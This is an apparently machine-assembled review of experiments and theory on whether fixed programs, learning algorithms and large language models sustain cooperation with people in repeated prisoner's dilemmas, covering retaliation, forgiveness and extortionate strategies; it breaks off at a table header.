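# Can AI agents sustain cooperation with people in repeated social dilemmas?

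## Repeated social dilemmas and how cooperation can last

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by not cooperating, but all end up worse off if nobody cooperates. Fishing crews that share one stock of fish face such a dilemma, and so do two shops that could both do well by keeping their prices up. If the parties meet only once, they have little reason to cooperate. If they expect to meet again, each can base its next move on what the other did last time, which is sometimes enough to keep both cooperating. Experiments on the question go back to 1950, when the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two economists play a small game for points. In a growing number of experiments, one of the players is a program with a fixed rule, an algorithm that learns as it plays, or a large language model. A large language model is an AI system trained on text, and it reads the rules and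 history of the game as text and answers with a move or a message.

### One round and many rounds

The standard two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma. Both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects on a cooperator earns T, the temptation. Each earns R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. A player who cooperates alone earns S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, the values that Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used for people playing against the language model GPT-5.2, it looks like this (the row player's points come first):

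| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Player defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

Defecting earns a player 37 points instead of 30 if the partner cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 if the partner defects. So two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 17 each, when they could have had 30 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would not help much, since 37 and 0 average 18.5.

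In a repeated dilemma, the same two players can play more than one round. In most laboratory experiments, a random draw after each round decides whether another follows. The chance of another round is the continuation probability, δ, and the whole series of rounds with one partner is a supergame. With δ = 0.8, a supergame lasts five rounds on average, but the players don't know during any round whether it is the last.

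Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the first defection by either side and defecting for the rest of the supergame after that. A player who always cooperates can expect

30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30/(1 − δ).

A player who defects straight away gets 37 once. From then on the partner defects, the best reply is to defect as well, and the expected total is

37 + 17δ/(1 − δ).

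Cooperating does at least as well as defecting when 30 ≥ 37(1 − δ) + 17δ, which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 7/20 = 0.35. At δ = 0.8, cooperating earns 150 points and defecting earns 105. Because the chance of another round never changes, this comparison is the same in every round, so it never pays to start defecting.

This breaks down when both players know which round is last. Nothing follows that round, so both defect in it. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect what comes next, so they defect there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Real people get there slowly, if at all. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), students played up to 30 supergames, each a repeated game with a known length of four or eight rounds. In the eight-round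 game with the milder payoffs, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% over the session, even though cooperation collapsed at the end of each supergame. Most players had settled on cooperating up to some round and defecting from then on. The best reply to a partner who plans to defect from round seven is to defect from round six, so defection gradually started earlier, but after 30 supergames it still had not reached the first round.

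Players distinguish between a fixed ending and a random one. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked participants after each round how likely their partner was to cooperate next. Among pairs who had both cooperated for seven rounds, the average answer for round eight was below 60% if that round was the last, and above 95% if the game continued with probability 7/8. Earlier, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared fixed and random endings in games of the same expected length and found significantly more cooperation when the ending was random.

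### Why beliefs about the partner decide

A δ of at least 0.35 makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by switching alone. Two grim trigger players form one whenever δ is at least 0.35. Two players who always defect form one at any δ, because cooperating with someone who always defects earns 0 points instead of 17 and brings no later benefit. The same game can therefore have both a good equilibrium and a bad one, and which one a pair reaches depends on what each player expects of the other.

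Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of the experiments, measure how much confidence a player needs. Imagine that the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects. At δ = 0.8 the expected points are:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays grim trigger** | 150 | 68 |
| **Player always defects** | 105 | 85 |

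Opening with cooperation gains 45 points against a grim trigger player and loses 17 against a defector, so it is worth the risk if the chance of meeting a grim trigger player is above 17/62, or about 27%. The required chance falls as δ rises. When δ is 0.35, a player would have to be certain that the partner plays grim trigger. When δ is 24/37, or about 0.65, a 50% chance is enough, and economists call cooperation "risk dominant" from this value upwards. The sucker's payoff affects this calculation, although it does not affect the 0.35 threshold.

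People bring different beliefs to the game. Aoyagi and colleagues found that participants who used different strategies also expected different things of their partners, and that most played sensibly given those expectations. These differences persist with experience because the events that would correct a wrong belief seldom happen. Someone who never risks cooperating learns little about how many partners would have cooperated in return.

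### The strategies and the other games

A strategy is a complete plan for what to do first and after every possible history of play. A few simple strategies come up often.

- Always cooperate and always defect take no notice of the partner.
- Tit for tat: cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move. A suspicious variant opens with a defection.
- Generous tit for tat: the same, except that the player lets a defection pass with a set probability.
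- Grim trigger: cooperate until the first defection, then defect for good.
- Win-stay lose-shift: repeat the last move if it paid well (T or R), otherwise change it. This comes to cooperating whenever both players made the same move in the round before.

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, point out that two players using grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift can be in an equilibrium that holds even after a defection, but two tit for tat players generally cannot, because punishing a defection earns the punisher less than ignoring it. If one tit for tat player defects by accident and the other retaliates, their payoffs alternate endlessly between 37 and 0. At δ = 0.8, this is worth about 103 points to the retaliator, compared with 150 for ignoring the defection. A strictly self-interested player would therefore ignore it, so the threat to retaliate is not fully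 credible, though people play tit for tat anyway.

Not every experiment with machines uses the prisoner's dilemma. Five other games matter:

- Chicken has the same temptation to defect, but mutual defection is the worst result for both, so each would sooner give way than clash.
- In the battle of the sexes both players want to end up at the same choice, and each prefers a different one.
- In the stag hunt joint cooperation is the best result for everyone, but cooperating alone is the worst, so the only reason to hold back is doubt about the partner.
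- In the trust game one player hands money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to give back.
- In the public goods game each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally, so that free riders gain.

Embrey and colleagues note that a public goods game with two players and two choices is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma in which defecting gains a player the same amount whatever the partner does.

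### How people play with each other

Any claim about a machine partner needs a human baseline, and the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette is the best one available. They pooled the raw data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. The data cover one-shot games and games with a random ending. Nearly three quarters of the participants came from papers that one of the two had co-written, but the main results hold without them. Most of the figures concern the first round of a repeated game (a "supergame"), before either player has a move to react to.

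The chance of future rounds strongly affects cooperation, but only once people have some practice. For one fixed set of payoffs, the fitted rate of first-round cooperation in the first supergame is 49% when the chance of another round (δ) is 0.105 and 62% when it is 0.895. By the fifteenth supergame, the rates are 20% and 81%. This probably explains why the earliest experiments, which gave people one supergame per condition, found so little effect of repetition. It is also a reason to be cautious about any human-machine experiment with only one supergame.

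As expected, people cooperate less when they gain more by defecting on a cooperator or lose more by cooperating alone. They also cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium. In the fifteenth supergame, 17% of players opened with cooperation in games where it could not be an equilibrium, compared with 53% where it could and 63% where it was also risk dominant. So even in games that favour cooperation, more than a third of experienced players opened with defection, and the rate varied widely between experiments. Cooperation rates become very high only when players need very little confidence in each other.

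Luck also affects whether people cooperate. People whose last partner cooperated in the first round were 12 percentage points more likely to do the same with their next partner, who was usually someone else. If the previous supergame lasted fifteen rounds instead of five, that likelihood rose by another six points. In games where cooperation can be an equilibrium, Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between cooperation and altruism, patience, gender or attitude to risk. People in these games seem to cooperate mostly because they expect to earn more by doing so.

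As for strategies, three do most of the work. Always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat together make up the majority in 15 of the 17 experimental conditions for which the survey lists estimates. Win-stay lose-shift, a success in computer simulations, is never common among people. The mix shifts with the game. In one experiment that asked participants for their strategies outright, with payoffs fairly hostile to cooperation, the share choosing always defect fell from 53% at δ = 0.5 to 14% at δ = 0.9, while tit for tat rose from 5% to 39%. (At δ = 0.95, oddly, always defect was back up at 22%.)

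Own cooperation is the share of rounds in which one player cooperates, and joint cooperation is the share in which both do. If each player cooperates in 70% of rounds, joint cooperation can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how often they defect in the same rounds. Comparing one study's own rate with another's joint rate can therefore show a difference even when players cooperated equally often in both studies.

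### Working out a strategy from choices

Asking people for their strategy has a drawback, because they may never have thought in terms of a complete plan before. The alternative is to infer their strategy from their choices. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, introduced strategy frequency estimation, the method that most later studies use.

The researcher assumes that each person follows one strategy from a list of candidates but slips with some probability γ in any round. If a person's choices agree with a strategy in m rounds and disagree in n, the probability of those choices under that strategy is (1 − γ)^m × γ^n. For example, if a player's ten moves match tit for tat nine times and always defect three times, and γ = 0.1, those moves are about 530,000 times as likely under tit for tat as under always defect. The researcher then uses a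 computer to find the slip rate and the share of each strategy that make the whole group's choices most likely. The resulting mix, such as 40% always defect and 40% grim trigger, describes the group better than it describes any one person.

In tests, the method recovered the right shares from simulated data, and its estimates agreed with the strategies that participants had picked for themselves. But the estimates depend on which strategies are on the list. If a popular strategy is missing, the method assigns its share to the most similar one listed.

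Researchers also disagree about whether people follow fixed rules. The economist Yves Breitmoser has argued that experienced players mostly randomise after the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette object that five fixed strategies exactly fit 79% of play in supergames of three rounds or more. However, the average supergame in their data lasted about three rounds, and a short record is easy to fit, which weakens this evidence. In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Romero and Rosokha (2023) let participants specify strategies that included chance, and a majority did so. Over time, though, their strategies became less random and moved towards tit for tat, grim trigger and always defect, so the study gives some support to both views.

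However good the list of strategies is, no statistical method can tell always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger apart if nobody defects, because they differ only in what a player does after a defection. The estimates are therefore weakest where cooperation is most successful. Anwar and Georgalos counted the rounds that followed a defection, which are the ones that can be used to distinguish these strategies. Against the language model, such rounds made up 46.5% of the total without chat and fewer than one in six with chat. A finding that people "cooperate unconditionally" with a machine may mean only that the machine never defected.

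### Three kinds of machine partner and two tests

The oldest type of machine partner follows a fixed strategy, which gives researchers control over its behaviour. In 1978, in the first experiment with a random ending, participants were told that they faced a "programmed opponent", although an experimenter was playing tit for tat by hand. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told participants that the computer would play grim trigger, so they knew how it would respond and only had to work out their best plan. With the study's payoffs, that plan was to cooperate throughout whenever δ was above 0.5. Students did respond to δ, with 10% opening with cooperation at δ = 0.1 and 76% at δ = 0.7. Yet only 2% played the best plan throughout, and 52% at some point went back to cooperating after they had defected, when the computer was certain to defect for the rest of the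 supergame. Some of what looks like distrust or generosity towards a machine may therefore be a mistake in working out the best plan.

A learning algorithm starts without a fixed rule and adjusts its play based on the points it earns. Nobody writes a strategy for the game into a large language model, so researchers have to infer one from its moves, as they do with people.

Researchers test all of these machines in two ways that are easy to confuse. They test whether the machine cooperates well with people, meaning that the pair reaches and keeps joint cooperation, and whether it behaves as people do. Kasberger and colleagues ran the second test on Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each move is worth in each situation. They had algorithms play algorithms and people play people in twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma. With the standard settings,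 people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, and significantly more in eight. Pairs of algorithms that stayed together throughout training also hardly ever learned grim trigger and often used win-stay lose-shift, the rule that people avoid. Because no person played with an algorithm, these results don't show how well the two would cooperate.

People may cooperate less with a program than with other people even when it plays like a person. For *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,847 people online and gave some of them a human partner and others an "imitator", a program that drew its moves from the recorded play of a real participant in the same situation. Participants knew what the imitator was. At all three continuation probabilities tested, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.85, people cooperated significantly less with it than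 with other people. They cooperated even less with a program that had learned to maximise its own points. The programs' earnings went to nobody, so exploiting a program cost no one any money, and some participants may have cooperated less for that reason.

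## Retaliating and forgiving after a defection

In a repeated game, someone eventually defects, deliberately or by mistake, and their partner has to decide how to respond. Never retaliating invites more defection, but a player who never forgives can't restore cooperation after even a single mistake. Researchers have looked for a balance between retaliation and forgiveness since about 1980, first by having programs play each other and later with people and language models.

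### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of a computer tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Researchers submitted fourteen programs, and each program played 200 rounds against every other, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Tit for tat, the shortest program, had the highest total score. It also won Axelrod's second tournament, which drew 62 entries, even though the entrants knew it had won the first.

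Nearly all the programs near the top were "nice", Axelrod's word for never defecting first. Among the nice programs, the forgiving ones did better. Grim trigger came last among them in the first tournament, because some opponents tried an early defection and could never get back to cooperation. But a program could be too forgiving. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if someone had entered it, but it came 24th in the second because some of the new programs probed for lenient opponents and exploited them.

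A tit for tat player can never earn more than its partner in the same game, because it defects only after its partner has defected. It won on total points because most of its games settled into joint cooperation, so its success depended on who else had entered. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) point out in *Nicer Than Humans* that no single strategy outperforms all the others, and in later tournaments strategies trained by computer did better than tit for tat.

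### How one mistake becomes a feud

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments always made the move they meant to make. People press the wrong button, and outside the laboratory they also misread each other. Suppose two tit for tat players face the payoffs 37, 30, 17 and 0, and player A defects by accident in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player A** | cooperates | defects (mistake) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
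| **Player B** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| **Points (A, B)** | 30, 30 | 37, 0 | 0, 37 | 37, 0 | 0, 37 |

From round 2 on, the players take turns defecting, each in response to the other's last defection, and each earns an average of 18.5 points a round instead of 30. Another mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, each of the four possible outcomes comes up a quarter of the time in the long run. The average is then (30 + 37 + 0 + 17)/4 = 21 points a round, the same as if both players chose every move by tossing a coin.

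If both players use grim trigger, the same mistake leaves them with 17 points each for the rest of the supergame. Two win-stay lose-shift players recover quickly. Both defect in the round after the mistake and do badly, so they switch back to cooperation.

Generous tit for tat gets out of the feud by chance. The player lets each defection pass with probability q, and the question is how high q can be before it pays the partner to defect. Take a game that practically never ends. A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R = 7 points straight away. With probability 1 − q the generous player retaliates in the next round, and the partner gets 0 instead of 30. So a single defection doesn't pay as long as 7 ≤ 30(1 − q), which puts q at 0.77 or less. A partner who defects in every round gets 37 when the generous player lets it pass and 17 otherwise, or 17 + 20q on average.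 This is no better than 30 as long as q is at most 13/20. The lower of the two limits decides:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{0.77, 0.65} = 0.65.

With q = 0.65, a mistake has a 0.35 chance of provoking retaliation, and each retaliation has a 0.35 chance of provoking another. The expected number of retaliations is therefore 0.35 + 0.35² + 0.35³ + … = 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. The pair earns 23 fewer points in a round when one player defects on the other than when both cooperate, so two generous players lose about 35 points on average after a mistake, including 23 from the mistake itself. Two ordinary tit for tat players keep retaliating without limit and lose 23 points every round.

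A player this generous earns about 6 points a round against someone who always defects, while a tit for tat player would earn 17 after the first round. The limit of 0.65 also assumes a very long game. At δ = 0.8, the 37 points that a constant defector collects in the first round count for more, and q can't be higher than about 0.56. A player who forgives at exactly the limit gives the partner no reason to prefer cooperation, so a machine should forgive somewhat less often than that.

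### What people do when moves can go wrong

People facing this problem are mostly patient, but they don't forgive at random. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated games that continued after each round with probability 7/8. In most sessions, the computer changed each intended move to its opposite with probability 1/8. Players knew when the computer had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's. Over eight rounds, a partner who always meant to cooperate would still appear to defect at least once about two-thirds of the time.

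The study separates two things that "forgiving" usually covers. Leniency is continuing to cooperate after the partner's first defection. Forgiveness, in the narrower sense, is going back to cooperation after having punished. With the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, the rates in the last four supergames were:

| | No errors | Error in 1 move of 16 | Error in 1 move of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
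| **Own cooperation, all rounds** | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| **Leniency** | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| **Forgiveness** | 19% | 47% | 32% |

People were much more patient when a defection might have been an accident. Many wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. A moderate error rate did not measurably reduce cooperation, but a rate of one in eight did, despite this patience. People were, if anything, more patient at the lower error rate, and Fudenberg and colleagues had no explanation for this.

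Patience also depended on what cooperation was worth. The study varied the ratio of the benefit a cooperator gives to the cost of giving it. At a ratio of 1.5, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. At ratios of 2 and above, they cooperated in 49% to 61%. Forgiveness started to rise at a higher ratio than leniency did. People returned to cooperation after punishing in 18% of cases at a ratio of 2 and in about a third at 2.5 and 4.

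The estimated strategies fit the descriptions people gave. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, people using the most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before responding, then either punished briefly or defected for good. Few people played plain tit for tat, and nobody seems to have played win-stay lose-shift, even in the condition where it was an equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues also checked whether people were playing generous tit for tat, which means forgiving at random, and concluded that most of the leniency came from looking back more than one round.

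A partner can exploit such patience. Someone who defects every other round never triggers retaliation from tit for two tats, and with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 would earn an average of 33.5 points a round, compared with 30 from joint cooperation. Generous tit for tat is harder to exploit because the partner can't predict which defections will go unpunished. In the experiment, though, hardly anyone seems to have exploited patient partners systematically, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones wherever cooperation could be an equilibrium. Even so, an estimated 23% of players always defected under the payoffs most favourable to cooperation with an error rate of 1/8.

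The basic finding of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* looks solid. FORRT's register of replications lists one later attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and it succeeded. The finding suggests that when accidents are possible, people will expect some tolerance from a machine partner and will often show some themselves.

### Extortionate and generous programs

In these experiments both players were people, so the researchers could not control how forgiving a partner was. Programs make this possible, and an odd discovery in 2012 gave researchers a reason to try it. William Press and Freeman Dyson, both physicists by training, proved that a player in a very long prisoner's dilemma can fix the relation between the two players' average earnings without any help from the partner. An extortionate player enforces

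own average − P = χ × (partner's average − P), with χ greater than 1.

If χ = 3, the extortionate player's gain over mutual defection is always three times the partner's. Anything that raises the partner's payoff therefore raises the extortionate player's by three times as much, and the partner earns the most by cooperating in every round. A generous player enforces a similar relation, but measured from the mutual-cooperation payoff R instead of the mutual-defection payoff P. When the pair earns less than it would from mutual cooperation, the generous player bears most of the loss.

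Both kinds of player need to remember only the last round. These are the chances of cooperating in the stronger version of each program that Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, used against people:

| Last round | Extortionate program | Generous program |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 69.2% | 100% |
| **Only the program cooperated** | 0% | 18.2% |
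| **Only the person cooperated** | 53.8% | 100% |
| **Both defected** | 0% | 36.4% |

The extortionate program starts by defecting. It always defects after the person defects, and sometimes even after the person cooperates. The generous program starts by cooperating, forgives some defections and offers a way out of mutual defection.

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a person who always cooperates with the extortionate program earns 1.91 points a round on average, and the program earns 3.73. Compared with mutual defection, the person gains 0.91 and the program gains 2.73, which gives the program its threefold share. A person who always defects earns 1. Against the generous program, always cooperating earns 3 and always defecting earns about 2.23. The reward for cooperating is therefore similar in both cases, at 0.91 points a round against the extortionate program and about 0.77 against the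 generous one. If people cared only about their own points, they should cooperate with either program.

Hilbe and colleagues had 60 first-year biology students play 60 rounds each against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous, without telling them how long the game was or that their partner was a program. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs and in 67.7% with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing a generous program. The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as the theory requires, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

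Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment. Against the stronger extortionate program, a person who cooperated 10% less gave up 1.1 cents a round and cost the program about 2.9 cents, a ratio similar to that in experiments where people pay to fine each other. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their choices. A less deliberate habit of roughly copying the program's last move could also explain at least part of this. People cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Someone with this habit will often defect against a program that often defects, whether or not they notice any unfairness.

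The result reversed only when people both played more rounds and knew their partner was a computer. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) paired 256 students with the strong versions of the same two programs for either 60 or 500 rounds, and told half of them that their partner was a computer. Among students who were told, the extortionate program earned 2.94 points a round over 500 rounds and the generous program earned 2.26. These students cooperated about equally with both, in 68% and 65% of rounds. Over 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. Among students who were not told, the generous program earned more at both lengths.

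Wang and colleagues found that participants who knew their partner was a program were more willing to cooperate after it had defected. They suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Participants may also have assumed that the program's behaviour wouldn't change, which would make punishing it pointless. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because nobody faced a human partner who was known to follow a fixed rule.

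It would be wrong to conclude that extortion makes a machine a good partner. Given the fixed relation between the scores, people earned about 1.65 points a round against the extortionate program in the long, informed condition and about 2.75 against the generous one, so the pair as a whole did better with generosity. Joint cooperation has a ceiling too. Even with a person who cooperates in every round, the extortionate program does the same in only 64% of them. What Wang and colleagues found is that a machine can profit from people's own cooperation without returning much of it. (In larger groups this is harder. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* shows mathematically that the range of shares a player can extort shrinks as the number of opponents grows.)

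### A robot that never forgives

Grim trigger is harsher than extortion because no amount of later cooperation makes up for one defection. In theory, this makes it the strongest deterrent. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, people had passed a quiz on the robot's rule, and the screen showed them the robot's next move before each choice. After a defection, cooperating earned a person 15 points instead of 30.

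Many people cooperated anyway at least once, including 52% of the students, 54% of a group of 149 online workers, and 40% of a further group of students who played longer supergames. Between a quarter and a third of each group did so in three or more supergames. This became less common with practice but never disappeared. These people may have lost track of the rule, or they may have been following a habit, brought from their dealings with other people, of trying to make up after a defection.

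People also defected after a good start, when the best plan was to keep cooperating. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing": the player guesses that the current round is the last and defects to get the temptation payoff. The guess is no more likely to be right in one round than in another. At δ = 0.7, continuing to cooperate was worth 250 points on average, and defecting was worth 190. Unlike the pointless attempts to make up, end-timing became more common with experience, and there were signs that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking did it more.

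A machine therefore has to expect that some people will defect for no good reason, even when they fully understand its rule, and that many of those people will then try to return to cooperation. Grim trigger turns each of these lapses into a permanent loss for both sides. A tit for tat robot would have resumed cooperating after one cooperative move by the person. The researchers chose grim trigger because tit for tat would have made the best plan harder to work out.

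### Language models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested how long GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model long since replaced by newer ones, would retaliate after a partner defected. The game had ten rounds, which GPT-4 was told in advance, and the payoffs were T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. One of its partners was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the remaining nine, earning 90 points to the program's 10. Had it cooperated from the second round on, it would have earned 72 and the program 82.

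The refusal to cooperate again persisted when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, changed the cover story and lengthened the game. When they described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins and varied the labels for the moves, joint cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two versions, both of which used coins.

Defecting was also the right move for a player who wanted points, so this behavior may not be grudge-holding. With a known last round, backward induction leads to defection in every round, which is the game's only equilibrium outcome. Defecting was also the best reply to this partner, which went on cooperating whatever the model did. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds and earned the most it could.

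There is good reason to doubt that GPT-4 reasoned this way when it had no information about its partner, though. It cooperated with a program that always cooperated in all ten rounds, including the last, where even a friendly player has a reason to defect. It earned 80 points when it could have earned 100. Its play looks more like grim trigger than backward induction.

GPT-4 went back to cooperating after the defection when Akata and colleagues added one sentence to its instructions, saying that other players sometimes make mistakes. They borrowed the idea from experiments on human forgiveness. The payoffs and the number of rounds stayed the same, so the equilibrium did too. Like the people in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, the model became more forgiving when it had an innocent explanation for the defection. But GPT-4 only had to be told that mistakes happen, while the people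 had played a game with real accidents, which shows how easily the wording of a prompt could shift that model's behaviour.

Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and repeated each game 100 times. They counted a model as forgiving if it returned to cooperation after a defection, and as retaliatory if it defected in response to an unprovoked defection. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave readily and seldom retaliated when the partner defected less than 30% of the time, and both cooperated more than people usually do. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the partner always cooperated.

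This result and the one for GPT-4 measure different things, so they don't really conflict. A partner that moves at random doesn't respond to forgiveness or punishment, so forgiving it gains nothing and always defecting earns the most. Llama 3 came closer to always defecting, and Fontana and colleagues also judged its play the most similar to people's. The friendlier models might have done well with a partner who returned their cooperation, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

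Language models still have a reputation for being unforgiving, but it comes from older models that have since been superseded. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) repeats that trust is difficult to restore after a betrayal, for both people and language models. It cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 for the claim about language models. Two of them are early versions of the work on GPT-4 and the work on the Llama models, and the Llama work found two of its three models quite forgiving.

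The best evidence on a more recent model playing real people comes from Anwar and Georgalos, whose participants played GPT-5.2 in supergames with a random ending. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64.3% of supergames, and the person defected first in all but one of these (0.4%). GPT-5.2 then almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in 59% to 66% of cases it kept punishing until the supergame ended. People punished in 32% to 72% of cases, depending on the condition, and for only 0.5 to 1.5 rounds on average.

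Anwar and Georgalos take this as a sign that GPT-5.2 is unforgiving in the way that GPT-4 was, but their own strategy estimates suggest otherwise. Without chat, 90% of the model's play fits tit for tat and less than 8% fits grim trigger, which should have been the main strategy if the model were unable to forgive. A tit for tat player keeps defecting for as long as the partner does, and an estimated 40% of the people in this condition always defected while another 40% played grim trigger. Against such partners, a punishment that lasts to the end may only mean that the person never went back to cooperating. The supergames also averaged only five rounds, so a punishment could last to the end without being long.

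The comparison with people is uneven for a similar reason. Without chat, GPT-5.2 hardly ever defected unprovoked, so most of the defections people had to forgive were retaliation for their own earlier defections.

On this reading, GPT-5.2 answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. To end the retaliation, the person has to cooperate first and score 0 points in a round where the model is still defecting. By contrast, many people let a first defection pass when mistakes are possible. GPT-5.2's approach may also make it a worse partner, because if the person plays tit for tat too, a single slip leads to the feud in the table above. When people could chat with the model before every round, its punishments were shorter, averaging 0.85 rounds.

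It is unclear how far this holds for other current models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) pitted models from several providers and generations against 13 fixed strategies, including grim trigger and a generous tit for tat that lets 10% of defections pass. The models had become alike in competitive games but not in cooperative ones, so one model's patience does not reliably predict another's. The results were more encouraging in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, which entered language models in a tournament like Axelrod's against 240 established strategies. The models scored as well as the best of these strategies and sometimes better. Like the winners Axelrod studied, they were nice, retaliated when provoked, and were generous. They adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy mid-game.

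Both studies used programs as partners, and a program can't feel cheated or try to make up. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines when Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 apologise after a round of the prisoner's dilemma and whether cooperation follows. But each scenario stands alone, so the design can't show whether a pair recovers over several rounds. A cleaner test of forgiveness would use a game with a random ending and a partner that defects once, then cooperates unless the model keeps punishing it, so that forgiving is both friendly and profitable.

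Language models also introduce a new kind of mistaken move. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests GPT-5.2 and three other models over ten rounds. If the software can't read a model's answer as a valid move, it asks again, and it records a defection if the second answer is unreadable too. A tit for tat partner would then retaliate for a badly formatted reply.

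## Learning to play with an unknown partner

A fixed strategy applies the same rule to every partner. Tit for tat works well with people who return cooperation, but it doesn't suit games such as the battle of the sexes, where neither move counts as a defection. Learning algorithms can adjust to their partners, but most cooperate poorly, and until about 2014 hardly any learned quickly enough to be worth testing with people.

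### Why learning to cooperate is difficult

A typical learning algorithm tries different actions, records what each one earns and shifts towards those that earn more. This works if the same action keeps earning the same amount. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, point out that it stops working when the partner is learning too, because what an action earns then changes as the partner adapts. They say this is why most algorithms fail to reach compromises that would earn them more. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, while two algorithms are still trying actions at random, each earns more by defecting, so both learn to defect. Once both defect, whichever one switched to cooperating would earn less.

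A repeated game can have bad equilibria as well as good ones, so a successful player has to do more than find the best reply to what the partner is doing now. It also has to steer the partner towards a good equilibrium.

An algorithm has little time to learn when its partner is a person. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, put the limit of people's patience at about 100 rounds. They ran eight algorithms against copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1, R = 0.6, P = 0.2 and S = 0. Five of the eight were still earning 0.40 to 0.45 points a round well after round 100, about what random moves would earn. Two others learned to defect within 100 rounds. Only S++ reached joint cooperation in that time.

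Trying things out can also do permanent damage. If the partner plays grim trigger, an algorithm that defects once to see what happens will never find out how much steady cooperation would have earned. De Farias and Megiddo show in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* that no algorithm can guarantee, against every unknown partner, a result close to the best that the available strategies could have achieved. A guarantee is possible only against partners whose behaviour eventually stops depending on what happened early on. Some people fit this description because they punish a defection only briefly, but others punish it for good.

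### Why minimising regret leads to defection

An algorithm can learn faster if it is given a set of ready-made strategies, called experts, and only has to learn which one to follow. Many such algorithms evaluate the experts using regret, which is the difference between what the best expert would have earned against the partner's actual moves and what the algorithm earned.

Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, shows what is wrong with this using 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat. The payoffs are again 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the two experts are always cooperate and always defect. Per round, the results are:

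| | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
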